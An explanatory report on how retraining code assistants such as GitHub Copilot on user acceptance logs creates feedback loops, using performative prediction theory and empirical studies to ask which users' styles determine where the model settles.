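# Which users determine where a code assistant settles when it is retrained on acceptance data

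## How acceptance data retrains an assistant, and what a stable point is

A code assistant is software that runs inside a programmer's editor, reads the code around the cursor and suggests what comes next as she types. She can accept or reject each suggestion. Writing assistants do the same for prose. The companies behind these products can record what users do with the suggestions and train later versions of the model on those records. This creates a loop, because the model influences what people write, and what they write is used to train the next model. Under some conditions the loop settles, meaning that retraining returns the model already in use. Users react to suggestions differently, so where the loop settles may depend on some users much more than on others. Whether the most easily influenced users decide it, as people often assume, depends on what the company logs and how it uses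 the log.

### From a suggestion to a training example

GitHub Copilot is a convenient example because its makers have published fairly detailed accounts of it. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the product, Copilot combines the code around the cursor with other context, such as snippets from open tabs, and sends the result to a large language model as a prompt. Filters check the response for harmful or insecure code. The editor displays what passes and adds it to the file only if the user accepts it.

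The documentation of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, describes two forms the suggestion can take. Ghost text is dimmed text at the cursor that continues the current line or block. A next edit suggestion proposes a change to existing code, sometimes several lines away. The user presses Tab to accept a suggestion and Escape to dismiss it. She can also accept just the next word of ghost text, ignore the suggestion and keep typing, or accept it and rewrite it a minute later.

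A log of all this could hold the surrounding code, the suggestion, the user's response, and the text that stood in the file some time afterwards. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* lists what GitHub collects for training, including outputs that the user accepted or modified, the code near the cursor, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. (Since 24 April 2026 GitHub has used such data from its Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out.)

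The same log can feed quite different kinds of training. Suppose the assistant offers two ways to build a list, a compact one-line expression and a call to a library function. The user accepts the one-liner and then rewrites it as an ordinary loop. What the next model learns from this depends on the training rule:

- If the developer trains on all final text, the loop goes into the training set.
- If the developer trains on accepted suggestions only, the one-liner goes in.
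- If the developer trains on choices among candidates, the record is that the one-liner beat the library call.
- If the developer trains with a reward for acceptance, the one-liner earns the reward and becomes more likely next time.

So one event pushes the next model toward loops under the first rule and toward one-liners under the other three.

### What GitHub does in practice

GitHub's actual training is more complicated than any of these rules. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes three stages of training for the model that produces ghost text. The team first trained a base model further on code from nearly 10 million repositories. It then fine-tuned the model (trained it on examples of the specific task) with synthetic cases of filling a gap in the middle of a file. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model through rewards and penalties, to encourage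 code that is valid, relevant and helpful. GitHub had optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but came to think that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the file.

GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, the finished changes that developers submit for review. The result often suggested no edit and performed worse than an untuned model. Finished changes lack the intermediate steps, and they contain almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. So the team fine-tuned on recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and later added reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the grader. Ordinary users come in mostly at the end, when the most promising candidates handle a small percentage of live requests and the team compares how often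 users accept or hide the suggestions before deciding what to ship. Over one summer the team tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the model in service.

This gives users less influence over the model than retraining on a log does, but their acceptance habits still help decide which model everyone gets. An older model's output can also shape a newer model without going through users. GitHub has since merged its separate suggestion models into one, and for its training data the team took ghost text from the older completions model and had a language model filter it for quality, according to VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026). VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) outlines the same broad stages as before: curated data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with graders,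 and tests on live users.

Retraining purely on users' reactions is therefore an idealization of what GitHub does. It is closer to what Cursor, a rival editor, does. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) notes that Cursor learns from live acceptances and rejections.

### Stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyzed such loops mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2021). They call a prediction performative if it changes the thing it predicts. The model's parameters are θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises while the model with those parameters is in use. The function D is called the distribution map. For an assistant, it reflects both how users react and which parts of their behavior the training rule keeps.

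Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, meaning the error of model θ on a data point z. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one induced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model θ_S that this step leaves unchanged:

θ_S = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_S)

The performative optimum θ_O is the model with the lowest error on the data that it induces itself:

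θ_O = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The two definitions differ only in the last term. A stable point is defined by comparing candidate models on fixed data, whereas the optimum is defined using data that change with each candidate.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stable point and the performative optimum with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, for example, the stable point is 0.25, with an average squared error of 0.188, and the optimum is about 0.33, with an error of 0.183. The error is lower at the optimum because the forecast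 there makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. By analogy, a company that aimed its assistant at the performative optimum could have a reason to make its users more predictable. Plain retraining doesn't take that effect into account, though it may still make users more predictable.

### When retraining converges

The loop settles if the data do not react too strongly to the model. To make this exact, Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if

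W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models θ and θ′

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. So ε caps how much the data can change per unit of change in the model. Two more constants describe the loss. It must curve upward everywhere by at least γ, which gives it a single clear minimum, and its gradient may change at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change. The condition for convergence is then

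ε < γ/β

When it holds, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

An example calculated for this text illustrates the condition. Suppose a single user's style is a number, such as the average length of her functions in lines. Without the assistant, she would write functions of length b = 10. With it, she writes (1 − s)b + sθ, where θ is the length that the model suggests and the pull s is the fraction of the way that she moves toward it. Retraining sets the next θ to what she wrote. For squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is s, so the loop converges whenever s is below 1. If the model starts at 0, it goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 with s = 0.5, and to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71 with s = 0.9. Both sequences converge to 10, so with only one user, pull below 1 affects how quickly the model settles but not where. At s = 1 she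 copies whatever she sees, and every model is a stable point.

If users react too strongly or too abruptly to the assistant, there may be no stable point. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is ½ or more and 1 whenever it is less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Users who dropped every convention as soon as the assistant adopted it would behave like this. More recent theory partly avoids the problem by replacing the single model with a set of models, from which the operator draws the deployed one at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies stable mixtures of this kind and cites a proof that one can always compute an approximately stable mixture efficiently.

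Two of the assumptions are doubtful for a real assistant. Large neural networks do not have a loss with one clear minimum, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover a commercial code model. The theorem also assumes that the distribution map stays fixed, so that the same model would induce the same data in March and in October, but programmers learn and get used to their tools. The result is better read as a guide to which quantities matter than as a forecast for any product.

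### Many users, one model

So far D(θ) has lumped all users together. To separate them, divide the users into groups and let w_g be the traffic share of group g, the fraction of the logged text that comes from it. Then

D(θ) = Σ w_g D_g(θ)

where D_g(θ) is the distribution of the data that group g produces under model θ. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Performative Federated Learning*, analyze this form for a setting in which many clients train one shared model without pooling their data. The stable point minimizes the weighted sum of the groups' losses, with each group's data fixed at what that model induces.

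They also find that convergence depends on the groups only through their average sensitivity, Σ w_g ε_g, so the whole system can settle even if some groups would not settle on their own. Suppose γ/β is 1, four-fifths of the traffic has sensitivity 0.5, and the rest has 1.5 (again invented numbers). The second group would break the condition on its own, but the average is 0.7, so the shared model converges. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, reach a similar condition for a harder problem with two nested layers of training. They weight each client by a priority that reflects its importance, whereas Jin and colleagues use its share of the population. A designer can therefore choose the weights instead of taking them from traffic.

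These results concern whether the loop settles, not whose style it settles on. A very reactive group raises the average sensitivity and may slow or prevent convergence, but it does not necessarily determine the outcome, as the single user with b = 10 suggests.

### Three meanings of "susceptible"

People use one word for three different properties of a user. The acceptance rate a is the fraction of shown suggestions that a user accepts. The pull s is how far a user's text moves from her own practice toward the suggestion, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Selectivity is how much her chance of accepting depends on which suggestion she sees. A user who accepts good and bad suggestions at the same rate has low selectivity, whether that rate is high or low.

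Suppose a user accepts 90% of suggestions because they match what she was about to type. She saves keystrokes, but her code comes out as it would have anyway. Her pull is zero even though she accepts most suggestions. The table lists her with three other invented users.

| User | Acceptance rate | Pull | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts what she would have typed, rejects the rest | 90% | 0 | High |
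| Accepts nearly anything and leaves it in place | 90% | About 0.9 | Low |
| Accepts nearly anything, then rewrites it her own way | 90% | 0 | Low |
| Rejects everything, but imitates the style of what she saw | 0% | 0.4 | Low |

A company cannot distinguish the first three from a count of acceptances. With a fuller log, it can detect selectivity by comparing how a user responds to different suggestions in similar code. Pull is harder to measure because the log does not show what she would have written without the assistant. The company would have to withhold suggestions at random and compare the code written with and without them.

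The acceptance rate depends partly on the assistant as well as the user. In its May update to the next-edit model, GitHub cut the rate at which suggestions appeared by 18.8%, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If both figures are relative changes, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, out of fewer shown (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00).

### The question in exact form

Write b_g for the own practice of group g or, where the model learns from acceptances or choices, for the suggestion that the group likes best. In the simplest models the stable point is a weighted average of these:

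θ_S = Σ v_g b_g, with the weights v_g adding up to 1

In more complicated models, v_g can stand for how far the stable point moves when b_g moves by one unit and everything else stays the same. v_g need not equal the traffic share w_g, because a training rule can drop part of a group's data, and the remaining data may partly reflect the model's own suggestions. So for each training rule, we need to find the weight v_g that each group's own practice or preference receives at the stable point, given the group's traffic share, acceptance rate, pull and selectivity.

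## Who accepts more suggestions, and who is moved more by them

Acceptance rate is by far the easiest to observe of the user traits that could affect the stable point. The editor records every acceptance, so GitHub can compare rates across hundreds of thousands of people, whereas measuring pull takes an experiment. The evidence on who accepts more is therefore fairly good. The evidence on who is moved more comes mainly from studies of people writing prose, and there is hardly any evidence on who is more selective.

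### Acceptance by experience

*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), a report from GitHub, Harvard Business School and Keystone.AI researchers, has the largest sample. It analyzed data on 934,533 Copilot users less than a year after the product's general release. It sorted users who had been active on GitHub before they got Copilot into fifths by their average number of actions in repositories. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions, and the most active fifth accepted 26.2%.

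The difference is modest. The least active users' acceptance rate is 5.7 percentage points, or 22%, higher than the most active users' rate. If both groups saw the same number of suggestions, the least active would supply 55% of the accepted ones and the most active 45% (calculated for this report).

It is also a difference in activity, which is only a rough measure of experience. A senior engineer whose employer keeps its code on another platform would look inactive, and a student who saves every small change to a public repository would look active. Copilot also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo when these data were collected, and a better model could change both the average rate and the gap.

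Users seem to accept more suggestions as they gain experience with the assistant, but fewer as they gain experience with programming. Dohmke and colleagues found that users accepted about 30% of suggestions in their first three months and more after that, with no sign of leveling off after six months. The number of accepted suggestions also rose with time since first use after they adjusted for how many suggestions each person saw. This held when they compared users with their own earlier behavior, so the rise can't be explained only by people who rarely accepted suggestions giving up on the product. The users may have learned to work with Copilot, or Copilot may have improved. Either way, these data support the claim that new programmers accept more suggestions, but not the claim that new users do.

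Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, have better information about who the developers were. They analyzed three randomized trials of Copilot, at Microsoft, at the consulting company Accenture and at an anonymous manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in all. Only the 1,521 at Microsoft came with hire dates and job levels. The authors split them by tenure at the company, by level, and by how many pull requests they had completed before the trial. For those who used Copilot, acceptance looked like this:

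| Developers compared | Acceptance rate | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter against longer tenure | 25.4% against 24.3% | 0.14 |
| Junior against senior level | 25.2% against 24.7% | 0.51 |
| Lower against higher earlier output | 25.9% against 24.2% | 0.01 |

The paper reports that longer-serving developers were 4.3% less likely to accept a suggestion. This is a relative difference, equal to about one percentage point. The p-value is 0.14, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven if tenure made no difference. Only the gap between developers with different levels of earlier output is hard to attribute to chance, and it is under two percentage points.

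The trials randomized access to Copilot, not experience, so these comparisons are observational, like GitHub's. They suggest that the gap is smaller inside one company. However, GitHub compared the extreme fifths, while Microsoft's figures compare halves, which would shrink any gap. If acceptance fell steadily with activity, GitHub's 5.7 points between extreme fifths would correspond to about 3.6 points between halves. Taken at face value, the p-value for tenure is compatible with a gap from slightly below zero to about 2.5 points (both are rough calculations for this text). The gap may be smaller at Microsoft because its developers resemble each other more than Copilot users in general do. They work under similar rules, and none of them is a hobbyist on a first project.

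Tenure made more difference to whether people used Copilot at all. By the end of the period, 81.6% of shorter-tenure developers had tried it, against 72.1% of the others, a gap of 9.4 percentage points with a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) of 2.2. Junior developers were also more likely to try it than senior ones, by 4.7 points with the same standard error. Shorter-tenure developers were more likely to still be using it more than a month after starting, but job level made no visible difference. Developers with lower earlier output, who accepted the most, were if anything less likely to keep using it (p = 0.085).

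Differences in adoption can therefore affect whose responses end up in a log more than differences in acceptance rates do. If the two tenure groups were the same size and every adopter saw equally many suggestions, the acceptance gap alone would give the shorter-tenure group 51% of accepted suggestions. The acceptance and adoption gaps together would give it 54%.

### Autocomplete and agents

Both studies concern an assistant that completes code as the user types. The relation between experience and acceptance seems to reverse with agents, which edit the files themselves after the user describes a change.

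The evidence is a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, which Schulz (2025) summarizes in *The productivity impact of coding agents* on Cursor's own blog. Junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, and senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. The rate of agent acceptances rose by about 6% relative to the mean for each standard deviation of experience. If the average user accepted 50% of the agent's edits, a user one standard deviation more experienced would accept about 53%. Schulz doesn't report the size of the gap for Tab.

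This is a vendor's account of research on its own product, though Schulz writes that Cursor would have guessed the opposite, that less experienced developers accept more from the agent. He suggests that experienced developers may give the agent better instructions and context, bring it better-defined tasks, or be more willing to accept its code because they are more confident that they can judge it.

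The first two explanations concern the quality of what the agent produces for senior developers. Only the third concerns how they respond to a given piece of code, and it hardly suggests that they are easily led. A developer who accepts edits because she has checked them and knows they are right may accept often and still be very selective. A company that labeled users "susceptible" by acceptance rate would pick out somewhat more juniors from its autocomplete log and somewhat more seniors from its agent log.

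### Differences between individuals

Acceptance rates also vary a lot between individuals, which averages by experience don't show. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to complete a short task with Copilot, then watch a video of the session and label what they had been doing at each moment. The programmers accepted 34% of about a thousand suggestions overall, but individual rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%.

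Some of that range is chance. Participants saw an average of about 49 suggestions each. If they had all had the same underlying acceptance rate of 34%, their observed rates would typically have ranged from about 21% to 47%, according to a rough calculation made for this report. The actual range is wider, but the programmers worked on eight different tasks, with at most four people on any one of them, so the study can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from the person and how much from the task.

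Participants with more than six years of professional experience accepted 30.0% of suggestions on average, and the others accepted 37.6%. The difference is in the same direction as in GitHub's data, but the authors say they had too few people to draw a conclusion. The variation within each group is more informative. Individual rates had a spread of about 14 points around the group's mean, several times the gaps at Microsoft.

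Experience is a poor guide to whether a particular person accepts a lot of suggestions. If Copilot users in general vary as much as these 21 did, a randomly chosen user from GitHub's least active fifth would accept more than one from its most active fifth about 61% of the time. For Microsoft's tenure groups, the figure would be 52%, close to chance. Both figures are illustrations calculated for this report, and they rely on the variation in one small study.

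A developer's own record is a much better predictor of acceptance. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six months of logs from a large technology company, covering about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion before she saw it. The network was right 97.3% of the time, but always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, since the reported scores imply that developers accepted only about a tenth of the suggestions in the test data. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 92.2% of the time.

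Accuracy depended most on two inputs. Removing the editor version lowered it by 7.4 percentage points, and removing the developer's own recent acceptance ratio lowered it by 6.5. Removing any other single input lowered it by no more than 2.4 points.

The second result doesn't prove that some people are inclined to accept suggestions, because Jiang and colleagues calculated the ratio over the previous seven days. A developer who spends a week writing routine tests may accept many suggestions because of the tests rather than her character, and her ratio would still predict the next acceptance. One of the two best predictors of acceptance, the editor's version, was a property of the tool. It mattered because it tracked the version of the model behind the editor. Developers accepted less with newer versions, which the company explains by saying that libraries had changed while the model still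 relied on older training data. The study had no data on the developers' experience.

### Why accepting more is not being moved more

Schulz describes acceptance as depending on how well the output matches the user's intent and on the user's threshold for applying generated code. One group can therefore accept more suggestions than another with the same threshold because the suggestions it gets fit better.

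Suppose, using invented numbers, that every developer accepts 50% of suggestions for routine code and 15% for unusual code, and that juniors spend half of their time on routine code and seniors a third. Juniors would then accept 32.5% of suggestions overall and seniors 26.7%. That is almost exactly the gap that GitHub found, even though a junior and a senior would be equally likely to accept the same suggestion in the same place.

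Assistants fit some developers' work better than others'. In an online appendix, Cui and colleagues point out that Accenture's developers work for clients in many industries and probably use more languages, including rarer ones, than developers at the other companies. Assistants tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. Within a company, newer developers may get tasks for which the model has seen many examples. None of the acceptance gaps above comes from comparing people on the same code.

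Even if a group does have a lower threshold, it doesn't necessarily have more pull, since people also accept what they were about to type. Mozannar and colleagues cite earlier research by Shraddha Barke and others that distinguishes two ways of working with Copilot. In acceleration mode, the programmer knows what she wants and the assistant saves her typing. In exploration mode, she doesn't know yet and uses the suggestions to find out. An acceptance probably has a pull near zero in acceleration mode, but the pull could be large in exploration mode, since she has no settled alternative.

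We can't tell whether a developer accepted a suggestion because it matched her plan or because she had no plan by checking how closely it resembles her final code. According to research that Jiang and colleagues cite, this similarity is one of the best predictors of acceptance, but we should expect it in both cases. The final code would resemble the suggestion either because she was going to write that anyway or because she copied it.

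Users also edit many of the suggestions they accept. Participants in the study by Mozannar and colleagues often accepted a suggestion before checking it properly, because they wanted to read it with syntax highlighting or see where the next lines would go. They later edited 53% of the suggestions accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. So a habit of accepting first and reading afterwards raises the acceptance rate, but users may then change much of the text back toward their own practice. The study didn't measure how much they changed, and an edit could be anything from one renamed variable to a complete rewrite.

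Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in the trial at Accenture. Copilot increased how often developers there built their code (compiled it to see whether it works) by 92% (standard error 27), while the share of successful builds fell by 17% (standard error 7). Cui and colleagues mention the possibility that developers were accepting suggestions and then building the project to look for errors, in which case accepting a suggestion was a way of testing it. They treat this interpretation as tentative, and they found no clear drop in successful builds at Microsoft.

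If people who accept more suggestions also edited them less, the acceptance rate would at least be a rough substitute for pull. Jiang and colleagues had logs of the changes developers made to accepted suggestions. They checked whether accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who usually modify little or from those who usually modify a lot, and found no meaningful difference. How readily developers accept suggestions seems mostly unrelated to how much they edit them. However, the logs captured only changes made before the next suggestion was triggered, which may be only seconds, so they would miss later rewrites.

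### Text written with and without suggestions

For any feature of style that one can express as a number, a comparison of text written with and without the assistant gives a group's pull:

s = (average with suggestions − average without) / (the model's suggestion − average without)

The trials that Cui and colleagues analyzed had nearly the right design to estimate how pull varies with experience among professional programmers. Microsoft gave Copilot to a random half of its participating developers and kept it from most of the others for months. The estimate would have required comparing the style of the code from the two halves, separately for developers with short and long tenure, but the researchers didn't have access to the code, which was proprietary. They counted pull requests, commits (saved sets of changes) and builds instead.

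On those counts, newer employees seemed to react more. Copilot raised the output of shorter-tenure developers by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and that of longer-tenure developers by 8% to 13%. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant (the p-values lie between 0.21 and 0.28), and they concern the amount of work people produced, not its style. A developer who finishes a third more work without changing her style has a pull of zero. If the estimates are right, though, the extra output still affects the stable point, because a group that writes more code has a larger traffic share.

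Researchers have studied how suggestions change the text itself more closely in prose than in code. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about topics connected with their own cultures, with or without suggestions from a language model. With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved toward Western styles, both in how they wrote and in what they wrote about. The Americans gained more in efficiency. The Indian participants accepted a larger share of the suggestions and their writing moved further, even though they also modified the suggestions more often.

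This is the clearest evidence that a shared model can change one group's writing more than another's. But it doesn't show that the Indian writers had the greater pull as defined here, because the model's suggestions were closer to American writing to begin with, so the Americans had less distance to move. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model suggests 20-word sentences. One group writes 10-word sentences on its own and 13-word sentences with the assistant, while another goes from 18 words to 19. The first group has moved three times as far, but its pull is 3/10 = 0.3, while the second group's is 1/2 = 0.5. Judging who is more easily influenced would require dividing each group's movement by its distance from the model, or giving both groups suggestions that are equally far from their own writing.

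The difference between distance from the model and pull matters for the stable point. Distance depends on b and θ, so it changes as the model is retrained, while pull depends on how people respond. A group may look very susceptible in an experiment with today's model only because that model writes so differently from them.

Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) compared native and non-native English writers in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition Behaviour of Native and Non-Native English Writers*. In an online study, 156 people composed emails while an editor offered them zero, one, three or six phrases at a time, generated by the early language model GPT-2. Seeing several phrases helped people find ideas but slowed them down, and non-native writers benefited more from the additional choices. A writer looking for an idiomatic phrase is much like a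 programmer in exploration mode, so it is plausible that non-native writers have more influence on where a retrained model settles. However, writers can benefit from suggestions without moving toward them, since a phrase may simply help someone say what she already wanted to say.

It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to code. Programmers' code has to compile, and often has to pass review and follow a style guide, which limits how much a suggestion can change the way they write. But a programmer who is new to a library may have no habits of her own to return to.

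### What rejections show about selectivity

Selectivity is even harder to find in these studies, partly because programmers don't always evaluate the suggestions they reject. Mozannar and colleagues observed that programmers who were busy writing new code often rejected Copilot's suggestions by typing on without checking them. Someone who ignores most suggestions will have a low acceptance rate and may look selective, even though her rejections have nothing to do with the content.

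The prediction model's success also doesn't mean that developers accept suggestions without regard to content. Jiang and colleagues included some features of each suggestion, such as its length and similarity to the preceding code, and these hardly distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones. But as they say, the most important factor is whether the suggestion matches what the developer has in mind, which the tool can't observe when it makes the suggestion. Even a very selective developer would seem to accept suggestions regardless of content if the dataset left out the criteria she uses.

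A developer's average acceptance rate doesn't show how strongly they prefer one style over another. Suppose two developers each see equal numbers of loops and one-line expressions. One accepts 30% of each, while the other accepts 55% of the loops and 5% of the one-liners. Both accept 30% overall, but only the second developer's choices show a preference between the two styles. Offering junior and senior developers the two forms at random in similar code would show whether selectivity changes with experience. Experienced developers may have firmer preferences, or they may have learned to ignore differences that don't matter.

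None of these studies measures acceptance, pull and selectivity in the same developers. They support a small tendency for less experienced programmers to accept more autocomplete suggestions, and for more experienced programmers to accept more suggestions from agents. They don't show whether the people who accept more are also moved more, or choose less carefully.

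## Training on everything users write: the least influenced users set the stable point

If suggestions influence inexperienced programmers more than experienced ones, then training on all final text gives inexperienced programmers less influence than experienced ones over where the model settles. This follows almost directly from the definition of pull, though it depends on suggestions replacing what users would have written rather than adding to it. The worked numbers in this section are illustrations calculated for this report.

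### The anchored model

The formula for a single user's function length extends to groups, provided that users never forget what they would have written without the assistant. When the assistant suggests θ, group g writes

x_g(θ) = (1 − s_g)b_g + s_g θ

The developer logs all of this text and fits the next model to it. With squared error, the next θ is the traffic-weighted mean, Σ w_g x_g(θ). Setting this equal to θ and solving gives the stable point:

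θ_S = Σ w_g(1 − s_g)b_g / Σ w_g(1 − s_g)

So a group's weight is proportional to its traffic share times 1 − s_g, the part of its own practice that it keeps.

Suppose novices and experts generate equal traffic, and the number is the fraction of lists that a programmer builds with a compact one-line expression rather than a loop. Without the assistant, novices always write loops (b = 0) and experts always write one-liners (b = 1). Novices have a pull of 0.8 and experts a pull of 0.2. The first model learned from code written before the assistant existed, so it suggests one-liners half the time.

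| | Model suggests | Novices write | Experts write |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After one retraining | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| After two | 0.725 | 0.58 | 0.945 |
| Stable point | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The experts have half of the traffic but 80% of the weight. The novices count for less because most of what they put into the log is the model's own output. In each round, 10% of the log comes from the novices' own practice (half of the traffic times the 0.2 that they keep), 40% comes from the experts' own practice, and 50% comes from the model. The model learned its half from the previous log, which had the same composition. If we trace this back through the rounds, the novices' part is 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on, which adds up to 20%, and the experts' part adds up to 80%.

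The least influenced users, here the experts, determine where the assistant settles, even though the novices' writing changes far more. The novices go from writing no one-liners to writing them 64% of the time, while the experts go from 100% to 96%. It is a mistake to infer from the novices' larger change that the most influenceable users determine the result.

For given traffic shares, only the ratio between what the groups keep matters. If both groups had a pull of 0.8, their weights would equal their traffic shares and the model would stay at 0.5. With pulls of 0.3 and 0.1, the experts would have 56% of the weight. More traffic can offset a stronger pull. With the original pulls, novices would need 80% of the traffic to have as much weight as the experts.

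When most users are very easily influenced, a small group that isn't can largely determine the stable point. If a tenth of the traffic comes from users with a pull of 0 and the rest from users with a pull of 0.95, that tenth has 69% of the weight. In the extreme case, 1% of the traffic comes from users with a pull of 0 and everyone else copies whatever they see. The 1% then has all of the weight, but a company that retrained every month would need almost six years to get halfway to the stable point, and by then the libraries would have changed, and probably the users too.

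Data that the model can't influence have the same effect as stubborn users. Suppose a fifth of every training set is a fixed collection of old code in which half of the lists are one-liners. The model has no pull on this code, so the code gets a third of the weight, and the stable point drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

The formula assumes that the assistant suggests one-liners about as often as they occur in its training data. If it always suggests the more common form instead, the example has two stable outcomes. One-liners make up 40% of the lists in the log when the assistant suggests only loops and 90% when it suggests only one-liners, so whichever form it suggests remains more common. The second outcome depends on the novices. If they ignored suggestions, the two forms would be equally common even when the assistant suggested only one-liners. Easily influenced users therefore help keep the assistant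 on the form it starts with, though they don't decide which form that is.

### The model with the lowest error

The performative optimum gives the novices even less weight. The model's error on group g is (1 − s_g)(b_g − θ), so the average squared error is Σ w_g(1 − s_g)²(b_g − θ)². It is lowest at

θ_O = Σ w_g(1 − s_g)²b_g / Σ w_g(1 − s_g)²

In the example this is 0.94, and the novices have 6% of the weight. Moving the model toward the experts brings it closer to code that would not have moved toward it, while most of the novices' text moves with the model. The average squared error falls from 0.026 at the stable point to 0.019. Only the experts benefit, since the gap between the model and their code shrinks from 0.16 to 0.05 while the novices' gap grows from 0.16 to 0.19.

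*PROFL* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for steering a shared model toward the optimum, because the stable point may be far from it. Each client estimates how its own data change in response to the model, and training accounts for this. If a company did the same for an assistant with anchored users, it would further reduce the influence of the most easily influenced users.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two points is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. In the example, this limit is 1, the whole distance between novices and experts, while the actual gap is 0.14. So the theorem does not rule out a large gap when users react this strongly.

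### When users add to their own practice

There is another plausible assumption under which influenceable users do drive much of the result. Suppose that the number is now comments per function. Experts write one comment on their own and novices write none. The assistant suggests θ comments on average, and users keep a fraction ε_g of them in addition to any they write themselves:

x_g(θ) = b_g + ε_g θ

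The stable point is then

θ_S = Σ w_g b_g / (1 − Σ w_g ε_g)

With equal traffic and ε = 0.8 for novices and 0.2 for experts, the model goes from 0.5 comments per function to 0.75, then 0.875, and settles at 1. Novices end up with 0.8 and experts with 1.2. Of the 0.5 rise in the average, 0.4 comes from comments that novices kept and 0.1 from comments that experts kept, so novices cause 80% of the shift.

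Even so, the novices' own practice gets no extra weight. If either group started writing 0.1 more comments per function in its own practice, the stable point would rise by 0.1. Users who keep many suggestions amplify whatever the model has learned, but whether there is anything to amplify depends on all users' own practice, weighted by traffic.

The additive model also needs a natural zero, such as no comments at all, but the zero on the scale from loops to one-liners is arbitrary. If we called loops −0.5 and one-liners +0.5, the additive model would start at 0 and stay there. The anchored model gives the same answer whichever numbers we choose.

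Much of the mathematical literature uses additive reactions. One example is the coin whose bias depends on the forecast, so its stable point, μ/(1 − ε), has the same form as the one above. Perdomo and colleagues also simulate loan applicants who change their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Each further unit of change helps an applicant equally but is harder to make than the last, so she moves by ε times the model's coefficient, wherever she started. A programmer imitating a suggestion, by contrast, has no reason to go further once her code matches it.

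### Which coding habits fit which model

The anchored model fits choices between alternatives. A programmer names a variable in one style or another, and builds a list with a loop or a one-liner. The same goes for function length, error-handling style and the choice between two libraries. The additive model fits things that can accumulate, such as comments, log messages, tests and defensive checks, because users may keep what the assistant supplies and still write what they always wrote.

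Many habits will fall between the additive and anchored models. A programmer who was going to explain a function may not bother if the assistant has already done it. Let r_g be the fraction of a group's own practice that suggestions displace, so that the group writes (1 − r_g)b_g + ε_g θ. Its weight is then proportional to w_g(1 − r_g). The anchored model has r_g = ε_g, and the additive model has r_g = 0. If r_g were half of ε_g (0.4 for novices and 0.1 for experts), the experts' practice would have 1.5 times the weight of the novices', compared with four times in the anchored model. Users lose influence when suggestions displace their own practice, and they can adopt many suggestions without this happening.

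A company could test which model fits by having the assistant suggest fewer comments than a group writes without it. The group would then write fewer comments than before if the anchored model fits, and at least as many if the additive model fits.

### Stubbornness in models of opinion

The anchored model is a special case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which describes how people's opinions change as they hear one another's. Person i starts with opinion y_i(0) and has a susceptibility s_i between 0 and 1. In each round she updates to

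y_i(k+1) = s_i Σ_j W_ij y_j(k) + (1 − s_i)y_i(0)

where W_ij is how much attention she pays to person j. Someone with s = 0 is fully stubborn. The initial opinion returns in every round because, as *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) explains, it can stand for outside factors that continue to affect her. For a programmer these might be a style guide, a strict reviewer or years of habit.

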